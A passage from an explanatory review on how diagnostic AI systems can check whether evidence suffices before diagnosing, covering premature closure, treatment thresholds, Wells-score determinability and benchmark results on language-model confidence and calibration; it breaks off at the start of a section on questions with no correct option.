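# Evidence-sufficiency checks in diagnostic AI: finding missing tests or symptoms and returning to earlier stages before a diagnosis

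## Diagnosis with incomplete evidence, and what a system can do about it

A medical diagnosis is a judgement about which disease or injury explains a patient's complaints. Clinicians nearly always make it on partial information, because the patient forgets things, old records are at another hospital, or a test hasn't been done yet. A diagnostic AI system has the same problem, often a worse one, because it has only the information that someone has typed, scanned or spoken into it.

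One way to handle incomplete evidence is an evidence-sufficiency check. Before giving a diagnosis, the system assesses whether the available evidence supports the leading candidate well enough. If it does not, the system identifies what is missing and can go back for it by asking another question, requesting a blood test or looking at the scan again.

### How clinicians reach a diagnosis, and how they stop too early

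Medical writers often call diagnosis a "hypothetico-deductive" process. Ge, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Clinical Agents* that clinicians start with a set of hypotheses, collect evidence that narrows the set, and keep revising until they can close the case. The diagnoses still possible at any moment are called the differential diagnosis.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, give an example from intensive care. A patient has chest pain, shortness of breath and fatigue. These symptoms fit both a heart attack and Takotsubo cardiomyopathy, a sudden weakening of the heart muscle that often follows severe stress. The two conditions differ in severity, treatment and outcome. Coronary angiography, an X-ray of the heart's arteries, could help to distinguish them, but this patient has no definitive angiogram. Until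 there is one, both diagnoses belong on the list.

The evidence state is everything the clinician or system knows about the patient at a given moment. It records each finding as present, absent or unknown. If nobody took the patient's temperature, for example, fever is unknown rather than absent. Many diagnostic problems start when someone treats an unknown finding as absent.

Premature closure means settling on a diagnosis before the evidence supports it. The clinician stops looking and misses the finding that would have overturned the diagnosis. *Variability in documentation of neurological and psychiatric examinations among emergency department patients* (Mesbah, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes two habits of mind that lead to premature closure in emergency psychiatry. In anchoring, an early assumption cuts the medical evaluation short. In diagnostic overshadowing, staff attribute a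 physical symptom to the patient's psychiatric condition.

Siever and Tucci describe a teaching case in *Medical Clearance* in which a 35-year-old woman arrived after her family reported bizarre behaviour and suicidal threats. She seemed paranoid, and a psychiatric diagnosis would have been easy to make. But her heart rate was 135 and she had a slight fever, and blood tests then pointed to thyroid storm, a life-threatening excess of thyroid hormone. Her psychiatric symptoms went away once doctors treated the thyroid.

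The evidence on how often clinicians miss such patients because they stop early is suggestive at best. *American Association for Emergency Psychiatry Task Force on Medical Clearance of Adults* (Anderson, Nordstrom and colleagues, 2017) describes a study from 2000 of 64 psychiatric patients whose medical diagnoses had been missed. Clinicians had failed to obtain available history in 34.4% of these cases and had performed an inadequate physical examination in 43.8%. The mental status examination was inadequate in all of them. Because the study included only missed diagnoses, it cannot show how often an equally incomplete work-up still leads to the correct diagnosis.

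A 2010 study by the same group did include a comparison group. Patients with a medical cause for their symptoms who were admitted to psychiatric wards had received fewer complete histories, examinations and laboratory tests than patients admitted to medical wards. Primary care has a similar problem. I.M. Matters (2013), a periodical for internists, reported on 190 diagnostic errors there, and 78.9% involved a breakdown in the encounter between patient and clinician. That category is broad, and premature closure is only one of the problems it covers.

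### How often information is missing

To show how common incomplete evidence is, Zhou and colleagues cite findings that 13.6% of US primary care consultations had missing clinical information and that nearly 48% of psychiatric emergency cases lacked a sufficient physical examination. Both figures are much older than the 2025 paper, and the 48% may not mean what it appears to.

The 13.6% comes from *Missing clinical information during primary care visits* (2005), a survey that Peter Smith of the University of Colorado led in 2003. In it, 253 clinicians at 32 clinics filled in one questionnaire per visit, covering 1,614 visits. Laboratory results were the most common gap (6.1% of all visits), followed by letters and dictation (5.4%), radiology results (3.8%), history and examination findings (3.7%) and medications (3.2%). The clinicians thought 44% of the gaps were at least somewhat likely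 to harm the patient. These are their own impressions, but *Missing Clinical Information in NHS hospital outpatient clinics* restates the result as care actually suffering in about half the cases.

As eWeek reported at the time, the survey covered only important information that the clinician knew existed but that nobody had found by the end of the visit. It did not count tests that nobody had ordered. The 13.6% figure is therefore too narrow a measure for a diagnostic system, which has to account for unordered tests as well as missing results.

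However, it dates from an era of paper files, and clinicians with full electronic records had 60% lower odds of reporting a gap. Better technology has not closed the gaps. In *Impact of Information Technology on Information Gaps in Canadian Ambulatory Care Encounters*, a 2015 study of 1,800 visits, laboratory results were missing for 25% of physicians without electronic connections and 11% of those with them.

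The 48% goes back to a review of emergency charts that Szpakowicz and Herd published in 2008. According to Weston (2015), in *Psychiatric Complaints in the ED*, the review found a complete set of vital signs in 52% of cases and none at all in 6%. Siever and Tucci also report complete vital signs in 52% of charts. The "nearly 48%" is probably the remaining patients, whose basic measurements, such as pulse and blood pressure, were incomplete. That is a real gap, but a narrower one than an insufficient physical examination.

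More recently, Mesbah and colleagues reviewed 507 visits by the same kind of patient, adults with purely psychiatric complaints, to one US emergency department between May 2020 and May 2021. Staff had recorded some general neurological or mental status remark in 94.5% of the visits, often by ticking a box. They had recorded a psychiatric examination in 63.3%, cognition and memory in 7.5%, and reflexes in 1.4%. Some doctors surely tested reflexes without recording the result, but an AI system that reads the chart can't use a finding that isn't there, whether or not the test was done.

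A sufficiency check should look for critical gaps, which are missing findings whose results could change the diagnosis or the next clinical action. Other gaps don't need attention. *Leveraging LLM to identify missed information in patient-physician communication*, a 2025 study of common-cold consultations at US university clinics, found that physicians failed to ask about daily habits such as smoking in 19% of encounters, with no significant effect on the diagnosis. The researchers think their data may have been too lopsided to reveal an effect, but it is also quite possible that the answers would not have changed anything.

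Ordering every test is a poor way to find missing evidence. Anderson and colleagues cite a 1975 study of routine screening in which only 223 of 19,980 laboratory results were clinically significant. In a 1997 study they also review, 19% of psychiatric emergency patients had medical conditions, and the history, physical examination and vital signs revealed most of these, so the missing evidence is often inexpensive to collect.

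### Language models, agents and the staged workflow

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. Given a written case, it can list likely diagnoses with reasons, and many current models can also read images. On its own, it works with whatever information the case contains.

An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it question the patient, request a test or look up a guideline, then use the result to choose its next action. Several agents can share a case, for example with one reading scans and another planning treatment. The orchestrator, usually a language model itself, decides which stage or agent acts next. In the system that Ge and colleagues built, the orchestrator can call a specialised agent, consult guidelines and past cases, go back to an earlier point, or stop.

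Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MedChain*, provide a convenient map of the stages. MedChain is a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test cases with a scoring method, and it contains 12,163 cases from a Chinese medical website. The system under test starts with little more than the patient's main complaint and then works through five stages:

1. Referral: judge how urgent the case is and pick the right department.
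2. History-taking: question the patient, whose part a small language model plays. Liu and colleagues score this stage on which examinations the system asks for, so in practice it is also the test-ordering stage.
3. Examination: interpret the medical images and write a report.
4. Diagnosis.
5. Treatment.

A sufficiency check fits most naturally between stages 3 and 4. If the evidence is sufficient, the system proceeds to diagnosis. If not, it returns to the stage that can fill the gap, such as history-taking for an unasked question, examination for an unread scan, or referral if the patient is in the wrong department. A designer can also put a smaller check after every stage. MedChain runs forwards, with each stage's output feeding the next, so an early mistake carries into later stages.

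The models that Liu and colleagues tested were not good at choosing which examinations to request. The overlap between their requests and the examinations in the reference answer was 0.34 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.36 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.35 for OpenAI's o3, where 1 would mean identical lists. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

Liu and colleagues also changed how much the systems had to work with. They took away the patient's background, or supplied the correct output of the preceding stage, or handed over all the examination results without the system having to ask. The diagnosis scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, came out like this:

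| System | Normal run | Background removed | Correct earlier output supplied | All results supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.416 | 0.391 | 0.452 | 0.466 |
| InternVL2 | 0.438 | 0.370 | 0.448 | 0.455 |
| MDAgent | 0.396 | 0.328 | 0.450 | 0.400 |
| MedAgent | 0.411 | 0.308 | 0.403 | 0.313 |
| MedChain-Agent | 0.480 | 0.416 | 0.481 | 0.463 |

Removing evidence hurt all five systems, but supplying it helped less reliably. With every result available, GPT-4o-mini gained five points, MDAgent barely changed, and MedAgent got much worse. Some of the smaller differences may be noise. Still, missing evidence was only part of the problem for models of that generation, and a check that obtains the right test won't help if the system misinterprets the result.

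Reviewing the same evidence again is also no substitute for new evidence. Liu and colleagues' own system, MedChain-Agent, includes a feedback agent that reviews decisions and makes the other agents reconsider. In a version without access to similar past cases, adding this feedback raised the average score across the stages from 0.434 to 0.469 but lowered the diagnosis score from 0.472 to 0.430.

In *MedicalOS* (2025), agents worked through 214 patient cases and requested at least one examination in 188 of them. In the other 26, the interview alone was enough for a confident diagnosis. Of the 188, 80 took one examination, 32 took two, 23 took three, 50 took four and 3 took five. The system itself decided when to stop, and it may have stopped too early or too late. The referral results are a better argument for returning to earlier stages, because the system named the correct specialty in 50%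 of cases at the first attempt and in 62.15% after test results and follow-up questions.

### Four possible next moves

After the check, the system has four options. It can diagnose, committing to the leading hypothesis and moving on to treatment. It can route back to an earlier stage to fill a critical gap. It can abstain, giving no diagnosis and arranging nothing further. Or it can defer to a clinician, who decides.

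A system that abstains or defers does not name a disease, but deferring also passes the case to someone else. A system that prints "insufficient information" and halts has abstained. If it puts the case in a doctor's queue, it has deferred, and the doctor will still have to work out what information is missing unless the system reports it.

Routing back to look for missing information takes time and sometimes fails. In Smith's survey, clinicians or staff spent more than five minutes searching unsuccessfully in 36% of the visits with missing information. Tests also cost money, and some carry risks for the patient. In Ge and colleagues' design, when the system goes back and cannot get the information, it marks the item as unresolved and then has to choose again without it.

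In a hypothetical case, a woman comes to an emergency department short of breath, with a heart rate of 110. She has not coughed up blood and does not have cancer. She may have a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot lodged in the arteries of the lung, but another diagnosis looks just as likely. Her record does not show whether she has had recent surgery or a previous clot, or whether her legs are swollen or tender.

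Her evidence state has two findings present (breathlessness and a fast pulse), two absent (coughing blood and cancer), one judgement about the alternatives, and three unknowns (surgery, earlier clots and the state of her legs). A system that treated the unknowns as absent could diagnose at once. One that kept them as unknowns could send the case back to history-taking for the surgery and clots, and to a physical examination for the legs. It could also decline to answer or call in a doctor. Asking about the surgery and clots would take about a minute, provided she remembers.

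## What counts as enough evidence

Whether the breathless woman's record contains enough evidence depends on the standard used. A record meets the decision-threshold standard when no available test would change what the clinician does. It meets the determinability standard when the judgement would be the same whatever the missing items turned out to be. It meets the unique-identification standard when only one diagnosis remains possible. The same record can meet one standard and fail another, so whoever builds a check has to choose between them.

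### The decision threshold

Doctors treat some diseases on suspicion and others only when they are nearly certain. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives malaria and lung cancer as examples. Malaria can kill quickly, so a doctor may treat it even when it is not very likely. Chemotherapy is so toxic that a doctor wants to be almost sure a patient has lung cancer before giving it.

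Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, turned this habit into arithmetic. Suppose that no tests are left and the clinician must either treat or not. A patient who has the disease gains a benefit B from treatment, meaning the difference between how they fare with it and without it. A patient who does not have the disease gets only the side effects, a harm H on the same scale. If the probability of disease is p, treating gains pB on average and costs (1 − p)H. The clinician should be indifferent when these are equal:

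pB = (1 − p)H, so p = H / (B + H) = 1 / (1 + B/H)

This is the treatment threshold, which *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) expresses in the last of these forms. If the benefit of treatment is four times its harm, the clinician should treat when the probability of disease is above 20%. If the benefit is 99 times the harm, the threshold falls to 1%.

An available test splits this threshold in two. Below the testing threshold, even a positive result would leave the disease too improbable to treat. Above the test-treatment threshold, even a negative result would leave it probable enough to treat. The test can change the action only in between. Both limits depend on the test's sensitivity (the share of people with the disease who test positive) and its specificity (the share of people without it who test negative). de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023),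 in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, give the formulas:

- testing threshold = (1 − specificity) × H / [(1 − specificity) × H + sensitivity × B]
- test-treatment threshold = specificity × H / [specificity × H + (1 − sensitivity) × B]

These two limits hold only if the test is free and harmless. An expensive or risky test may not be worth doing even when the probability lies between them, especially near the lower limit.

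In a hypothetical example, the benefit of treating a disease is four times the harm, and a scan for it has 85% sensitivity and 90% specificity. By the formulas, the clinician rules the disease out if its probability is below 2.9%, treats if it is above 60%, and scans in between.

A patient arrives with a 20% chance of having the disease, and the hospital has a quick blood test with 95% sensitivity and 50% specificity. Of 1,000 such patients, 200 have the disease, and 190 of them test positive and 10 test negative. Of the 800 without it, 400 test positive and 400 test negative.

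Of the patients with a negative result, 10 out of 410 are therefore sick, or about 2.4%. This is enough evidence to withhold treatment, because even a positive scan would raise the probability only to about 17.5%, below the 20% needed for treatment. Of the patients with a positive result, 190 out of 590 are sick, or about 32%. They still need the scan, because a negative one would lower the probability to about 7%, below the threshold, while a positive one would raise it to about 80%.

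If the hospital had no scanner, though, the positive blood test would be enough, because only the 20% threshold would apply and 32% is above it. So to judge sufficiency, a system has to know which tests the patient can still have as well as the probability.

Finding the right values for B and H is much harder than the arithmetic. de Rooij and colleagues found only five studies that had estimated treatment thresholds for tuberculosis. Most physicians said they would not treat below a probability of 20% to 50%, while calculations from benefit and harm put the threshold for one common form at around 2% to 3%. Part of the gap may arise because doctors seem to count a death from unnecessary treatment as worse than a death from untreated disease. Basinga and colleagues (2007) questioned 28 health professionals in Rwanda and calculated a threshold of 2.8%. Including cost and regret raised it to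 11.9%, still far below the 52.5% the participants gave by intuition.

The threshold also depends on how much weight the patient gives to the treatment's harms. In Djulbegovic and colleagues' version of the model, doubling the usual weight doubles the threshold.

How ill the patient is can matter even more. Boyles and colleagues (2017) gave clinicians hypothetical cases of possible tuberculosis in people with HIV and calculated thresholds from their choices. The treatment threshold was 79.6% for a stable hospital inpatient and 3.4% for an unstable one. When a rapid genetic test was available, testing made sense between 8.2% and 97% for the stable patient and between 0.08% and 23% for the unstable one. At a 30% probability of tuberculosis, the stable patient should be tested and the unstable patient should be treated immediately, so a check with one fixed cut-off would get at least one of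 them wrong.

### Determinability and the Wells score

Often nobody has a trustworthy probability, but there is a scoring system that gives points for certain findings and recommends an action once the total reaches a threshold, T. When some findings are missing, the exact total is unknown, but it must lie between a lowest possible value, S_min, and a highest, S_max. If S_min is at or above T, the patient meets the criterion, and if S_max is below T, the patient does not. The judgement is determinable in both cases and undeterminable only if the range crosses the threshold (S_min < T ≤ S_max).

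The Wells score for pulmonary embolism is a good example. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England's health service, recommends a version with the points below. The last column shows the score applied to the breathless woman.

| Finding | Points | The woman |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of a leg clot (at least swelling, and pain on pressing the deep veins) | 3 | Unknown |
| Another diagnosis is less likely than a lung clot | 3 | No |
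| Heart rate above 100 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Surgery in the past 4 weeks, or immobile for more than 3 days | 1.5 | Unknown |
| Earlier clot in a leg or lung | 1.5 | Unknown |
| Coughing blood | 1 | No |
| Cancer, under treatment, treated in the past 6 months, or palliative | 1 | No |

A score above 4 classifies a lung clot as "likely". Scores go up in half points, so the threshold T is 4.5. The patient's heart rate gives her 1.5 points for certain, and the three unknowns could add as many as 6 more. Her total could therefore fall between 1.5 and 7.5, on either side of the threshold, so the judgement is undeterminable.

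Asking about surgery (or immobility) and earlier clots changes the range as follows:

| Her answers | Possible score | Do her legs still matter? |
|---|---|---|
| No to both | 1.5 to 4.5 | Yes |
| Yes to one | 3 to 6 | Yes |
| Yes to both | 4.5 to 7.5 | No |

If she answers no to both questions, the leg examination is the critical missing finding, because it alone decides whether her score reaches 4.5. If she answers yes to both, the clot is "likely" whatever her legs look like, so a system that required the examination before giving the Wells result would waste time. There may be other reasons to examine her legs.

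Determinability protects against missing findings but not mistaken ones. The analysis above accepts one doctor's opinion on whether another diagnosis is less likely than a clot, an item worth 3 points. If a second doctor thought the alternatives less likely, the woman's minimum score would rise to 4.5 and none of the three unknowns would matter.

### How well language models judge determinability

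Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026), in *ClinDet-Bench*, tested whether language models can make this kind of judgement. They took 16 scoring systems with clear thresholds, covering conditions such as pneumonia, appendicitis and sepsis, and a physician wrote 94 short cases. Every item was present in 32 cases, items were missing but the judgement could still be determined in 30, and the judgement could not be determined in the other 32. The model had to say that the patient met the criterion, that the patient did not meet it, or that it was impossible to tell.

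The researchers wanted to separate poor reasoning from ignorance of the scoring systems, so they first asked eight models to explain each one. They then tested each model only on the systems it had explained correctly, on average 88% of them.

They also used three prompts. In the basic prompt, they asked only for the answer, and in the second, they asked the model to think step by step. In the third, cautious prompt, they added that the person asking would be imprisoned and fined for any mistakes, and that the model should choose "unable to determine" if unsure. The table gives the share of correct answers under the basic and cautious prompts.

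| Model | Complete, basic | Determinable, basic | Determinable, cautious | Undeterminable, basic | Undeterminable, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.57 |
| o3-pro | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
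| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

With complete information, the models were nearly perfect. With the basic prompt, they were right on only 11% to 64% of undeterminable cases, and every error was a definite answer that the evidence did not support. Abstaining too often on determinable cases was a smaller problem.

Watanabe and colleagues tested 24 combinations of model and prompt and found that higher accuracy on undeterminable cases tended to go with lower accuracy on determinable ones (a rank correlation of −0.45). They conclude that reducing premature judgements "inevitably" increases unnecessary abstention.

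Their table does not support that. When they switched from the basic to the cautious prompt, all eight models improved on the undeterminable cases, and six did no worse on the determinable ones. The other two, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1, did worse on those. Each model faced at most 30 determinable cases, so the test could have missed a small loss. But the correlation seems to come mostly from differences between models, and the results show no sign that a given model must get worse at one task to get better at the other.

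The physician also went through the 125 wrong answers given under the step-by-step prompt. In 102 of them (81.6%), the model had assumed a plausible value for a missing item, and in 18 (14.4%) it had reacted to the mere fact that something was missing. (The paper puts the total number of responses at 333, but its counts for each model add up to 666, so the overall error rate was about 19%.)

Gemini 3 Pro made the first kind of error when it had to decide whether a man's pancreatitis was severe, which requires at least 3 of 8 points on the Glasgow-Imrie score. Four items were normal and four blood results were missing, so his score could be anything from 0 to 4. Gemini listed the missing results and noted that three of them would have to be abnormal, but still answered that he did not meet the criterion.

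GPT-5.2 made the opposite mistake with a newborn's Apgar score, where 7 or more is normal. The baby already had 7 points and the one missing item could only add to them, but GPT-5.2 answered that it could not tell.

Asking the models to check their own answers did not help. Under the basic prompt, o3-pro approved all 32 of its answers on the undeterminable cases, although only 11 were right.

The benchmark is small, and one physician wrote and verified everything in it. Nobody knows how large the gap between the models and real clinicians is, because the researchers did not test any doctors. They reasoned that human performance is "theoretically 100%" on a task with a fixed answer, but tired doctors also make arithmetic mistakes and assume that unmentioned findings are normal.

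Newer models do better, at least on an easier version of the task. *When to Stop Asking* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) is an October 2026 follow-up by most of the same team. It gave five models pairs of incomplete cases, one determinable and one not, and asked which was which. Guessing would be wrong half the time. The prompt included the scoring rules. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.5 chose wrongly in 34% of the basic pairs. At its highest reasoning setting, that fell to 1.7% (2 of 120 pairs). The other four models, with reasoning on, were wrong in 10% to 20% of pairs.

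The researchers then added one relevant finding to the undeterminable case, chosen to leave it undeterminable. Errors increased in all five models, with reasoning on or off. The error rate rose from 12.5% to 23.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 at its highest setting, and from 10% to 24.2% for Qwen3.5-27B with reasoning. GPT-5.5 at its highest setting rose only from 2 errors to 6, which could be chance. Watanabe and colleagues call this factor coverage bias, meaning that the models treat the amount of relevant information as a sign that there is enough of it. Adding irrelevant text to a case reduced errors, but most of this effect disappeared with reasoning on.

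This could be a problem for a system that takes a patient's history, because each question adds to the record but the critical information may still be missing. The researchers have not yet tested that situation, or single cases in this format.

### When a missing finding is unlikely to matter

Determinability is a demanding standard because a single improbable combination of missing values is enough to fail it. Gemini's answer about the pancreatitis patient was wrong under the benchmark's rules, but if three abnormal results out of four were very unlikely, a doctor might reasonably have acted on the same assumption. The main objection to the answer is that all four values come from ordinary blood tests, so there was little reason to guess.

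Chen, Choi and Darwiche (2014), in *Algorithms and Applications for the Same-Decision Probability*, measure whether the evidence is enough by calculating the probability that the decision would stay the same once the remaining findings came in. In one example, an intrusion alarm has four sensors, and the operator acts if the probability of an intrusion is above 55%. That probability is 60% if the two weaker sensors fire and 74% if the two stronger ones do. An operator using only the 55% threshold would stop looking for evidence in both cases. But the probability that the operator would make the same decision after reading the other two sensors is only 53% in the weak case, compared with 100% in the strong one.

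A probability far from the cut-off doesn't guarantee that more evidence would leave the decision unchanged either. In another example, with a cut-off of 50%, a decision made at 77.5% had a 78% chance of staying the same after all the remaining evidence was seen, while one made at 59.9% was certain to stay the same.

A determinable judgement is one whose same-decision probability is 100%. A designer could set a lower threshold, such as 99%, to ignore very unlikely combinations of missing findings. But the system would then need a probability for every combination, which a scoring system does not provide, and the calculation becomes extremely hard as the number of unknowns grows.

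### Unique identification

People who build tests for AI often use unique identification because it gives each case one clear moment at which the right answer becomes available. For example, *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mark the sufficiency boundary in its cases.

Unique identification is stricter than the decision threshold because it takes no account of consequences. In the blood-test example, 10 of the 410 patients with a negative result have the disease. The negative result is still enough evidence under the decision threshold, since a scan would not change anyone's treatment. Under unique identification, the evidence is insufficient for all 410, so the system would have to keep testing them.

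Clinicians are often right to act sooner than that. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* points out that withholding treatment harms a severely ill patient more than a less ill one. For an unstable patient with possible tuberculous meningitis, Boyles and colleagues found a treatment threshold of about zero. If a lung clot is likely and the patient can't have a scan immediately, NICE similarly advises offering a blood-thinning drug in the meantime, and stopping it if the scan finds no clot and none is suspected in the leg.

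Waiting until only one diagnosis remains makes more sense when the treatment is dangerous and the disease progresses slowly. Even then, if the list of candidates omits the patient's actual disease, the evidence can rule out all but one of them and still leave a wrong diagnosis.

A single diagnosis may also not be enough to decide what to do next. If a patient with a confirmed lung clot has failing circulation, NICE recommends a different drug and possibly clot-dissolving treatment. A missing blood pressure reading can therefore still be a critical gap after the diagnosis is confirmed.

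### The standards applied to one patient

Under NICE's guideline, a "likely" Wells score leads to a CT scan of the lung arteries. An "unlikely" one leads to a D-dimer test, a blood test for fragments of broken-down clot. If the D-dimer result will take more than four hours, the clinician should offer a blood thinner while waiting. For the breathless woman, the three standards then give these answers:

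| Situation | Is the Wells result determinable? | Is there enough for the next action? | Does only one diagnosis remain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and legs unknown, both tests available now | No | No, the score decides which test she has | No |
| History and legs unknown, no scan now and no D-dimer result within four hours | No | Yes, she should be offered a blood thinner either way | No |
| Recent surgery and an earlier clot, legs unexamined | Yes, "likely" | Yes for ordering the scan, no for months of treatment | No |
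| Scan shows a clot | No longer relevant | Yes for treating the clot | Yes, if the scan is right |

The second row is the most awkward for a designer because a check based on determinability would send the case back for a leg examination before anything else, even though the examination could not change the immediate treatment.

For a system that works with real patients, the decision threshold is the best of the three because only it accounts for how treatment and delay affect the patient. But someone has to supply the benefits, harms and probabilities, and the tuberculosis studies show that the answers can differ widely. Determinability requires none of those numbers. Where a guideline already provides a score, a few lines of code can calculate S_min and S_max without error. The language model then only has to read the notes and mark each item as present, absent or unknown. But if it marks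 an unmentioned finding as absent, the code will give a wrong answer with no sign that information is missing.

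## Why a model's confidence does not show that its evidence is sufficient

Using a model's confidence to judge whether it has enough evidence works only if confidence drops when important evidence is missing, and in most experiments so far it has not dropped nearly enough. A designer might consider this approach because most diagnoses have no scoring system like the Wells score, so code can't work out whether the missing findings matter. For example, the system might diagnose when the model's confidence is at least 90% and send the case back when it is lower. Researchers call this selective prediction, which means answering only when confidence is above a cut-off.

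### How to measure a model's confidence

*Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares the usual methods for estimating a model's confidence. The simplest is stated confidence, where the developer asks the model for a number, such as 85%.

Another method measures confidence using answer probabilities. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, which software can often read directly. If the model has to answer A or B, the probability of "A" serves as its confidence in A.

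The last method is to run the same question several times, say 20, with some randomness, and count how many answers match. But every run can contain the same mistake. In ClinDet-Bench, models that misjudged incomplete cases had usually assumed a plausible value for a missing item. If a model assumes in all 20 runs that the breathless woman's legs are normal, its answers may all match even though nobody has examined her legs. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* used agreement to measure confidence and found that even its best performers, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, were overconfident.

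### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping answers by confidence. Calibration is valuable because the threshold calculation depends on a reliable probability of disease, but a calibrated model may still fail to account for missing evidence.

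Suppose a model diagnoses 100 patients twice, first from the history alone and then with test results as well. It gets 40 diagnoses right the first time and 80 the second, and it reports 60% confidence every time. The model is perfectly calibrated overall, because 120 of its 200 diagnoses (60%) are right. But its confidence is useless as a sufficiency check, because it is the same with and without the tests.

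Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, therefore add another requirement: when new evidence changes the chance of a correct answer, confidence should change by the same amount. They show that the average squared error of a model's confidence is the sum of two parts. The first is the error in each patient's average confidence. The second, which ordinary calibration does not limit, is the error in how confidence changes as that patient's evidence changes. If every patient in the example has a 40% chance of a correct diagnosis without tests and 80% with them, the first part is zero. The model's confidence is still off by 0.2 each time, so the second part is 0.2², or 0.04.

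One of Li and colleagues' cases is a two-day-old boy who is vomiting bile, has a swollen abdomen and has not passed stool since birth. He has Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells. Li and colleagues gave a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, different parts of his record and sampled ten diagnoses for each. They also asked the model whether the information was sufficient and recorded the probability of a "yes". They then trained a copy of the model to predict how often its answers would be correct.

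| Evidence shown | Correct diagnoses out of 10 | Confidence before training | Confidence after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| History, physical examination | 4 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| History, X-ray | 4 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| History, X-ray, biopsy | 10 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The X-ray shows a blockage but not its cause, and the biopsy settles the diagnosis. Before training, the model's confidence was almost the same with and without the biopsy. After training, its confidence was still too high when it had only the patient's history, but a 90% cut-off would have sent the case back for the biopsy.

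Training can therefore make a model's confidence follow the evidence, at least on familiar kinds of cases. Training on exam-style cases reduced the same model's mean squared error on similar cases from 0.268 to 0.107. When Li and colleagues tested it on real emergency admissions, its error was 0.167, worse than the untrained model's 0.124. A hospital would probably have to train and test such a system on its own records. Applying the same correction to every model would not work either, because some untrained models were overconfident and others, including Kimi K2.6, were underconfident.

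### Next-word probability and the probability of disease

Pre-test probability is the chance that a patient has a disease before a given test result comes in. It depends on how common the disease is among similar patients and on this patient's findings so far. A next-word probability describes how a text is likely to continue, and it need not match the pre-test probability.

*Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2025) tested two models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama3-70B-chat, on the records of 660 hospital patients. Physicians had reviewed the charts and found sepsis in 43% of the patients, an abnormal heart rhythm in 16% and heart failure in 11%. The researchers turned each patient's vital signs and laboratory results into text and asked both models about each disease.

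AUROC is the chance that a patient with the disease gets a higher probability than a patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Answer probabilities averaged 0.499 and stated confidence averaged 0.509, so both were about as good as guessing.

The answer probabilities all fell between 0.323 and 0.337, so every patient got nearly the same number. Yet their calibration error for sepsis was only 0.07, slightly better than the 0.09 of a conventional classifier trained on the same hospital's data. The imaginary 60% model has the same problem, and a developer who checked only calibration would have missed it.

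When Gao and colleagues fed the models' internal representations of the patients into a trained classifier, it did nearly as well on sepsis as the conventional one, so the models did contain some useful information. Both language models are now old, and unlike the classifier, they had no examples from the hospital to learn from. Newer ones may do better, but someone should check their probabilities against real diagnoses before using them as p in a treatment threshold.

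### What happens to confidence when information is missing

Some evidence suggests that a model's confidence falls when information is missing. Nazzal (2026), in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, generated 45 short cases in which gpt-4.1-nano had to choose between Alzheimer-type decline and cognitive problems caused by depression. In cases that moderately favoured Alzheimer's, average confidence was 85% when the information was clear and 69% when something important, such as cognitive testing, was missing.

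But confidence didn't fall far enough. In cases that favoured neither diagnosis and also lacked information, confidence was still 64%, when 50% would have been about right. In moderate Alzheimer's cases with conflicting evidence, it was 73%, although only 44% of the answers were correct. Each of these figures comes from just nine answers.

Asking directly about the evidence may work better than asking for confidence. Nazzal's model also had to output whether it needed more information. The output was "yes" every time something was missing, but it was less reliable on some of the complete cases. Zhang and colleagues tried something similar in a game where Llama 3.1 8B guessed a city from a series of clues. The calibration error fell from 67 percentage points when they asked whether its answer was true to 35 points when they asked whether the clues were sufficient to make that answer the only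 correct one. An error of 35 points is a big improvement but still poor.

In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) added warnings to 500 medical exam questions, the strongest being that the information might be insufficient. GPT-5's average confidence fell only from 80.9% to 79.8%. The researchers count this as a failure, but there was little reason for confidence to drop, because they had not removed anything from the questions and GPT-5's accuracy did not fall.

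In another experiment, researchers replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose this option only 19.2% of the time, and its average confidence was still 69.1%. GPT-4o chose it 38.2% of the time.

### Questions with no correct option

Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) used a similar method in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, testing five models between November 2025 and April 2026. They took 500 questions from MedQA, which is based on US licensing exams, and 490 from AfriMed-QA, which draws on African medical schools, and removed the correct option from half of each set. The models could abstain if no option was appropriate. The false-action rate is the share of altered questions on which a model chose an option anyway.

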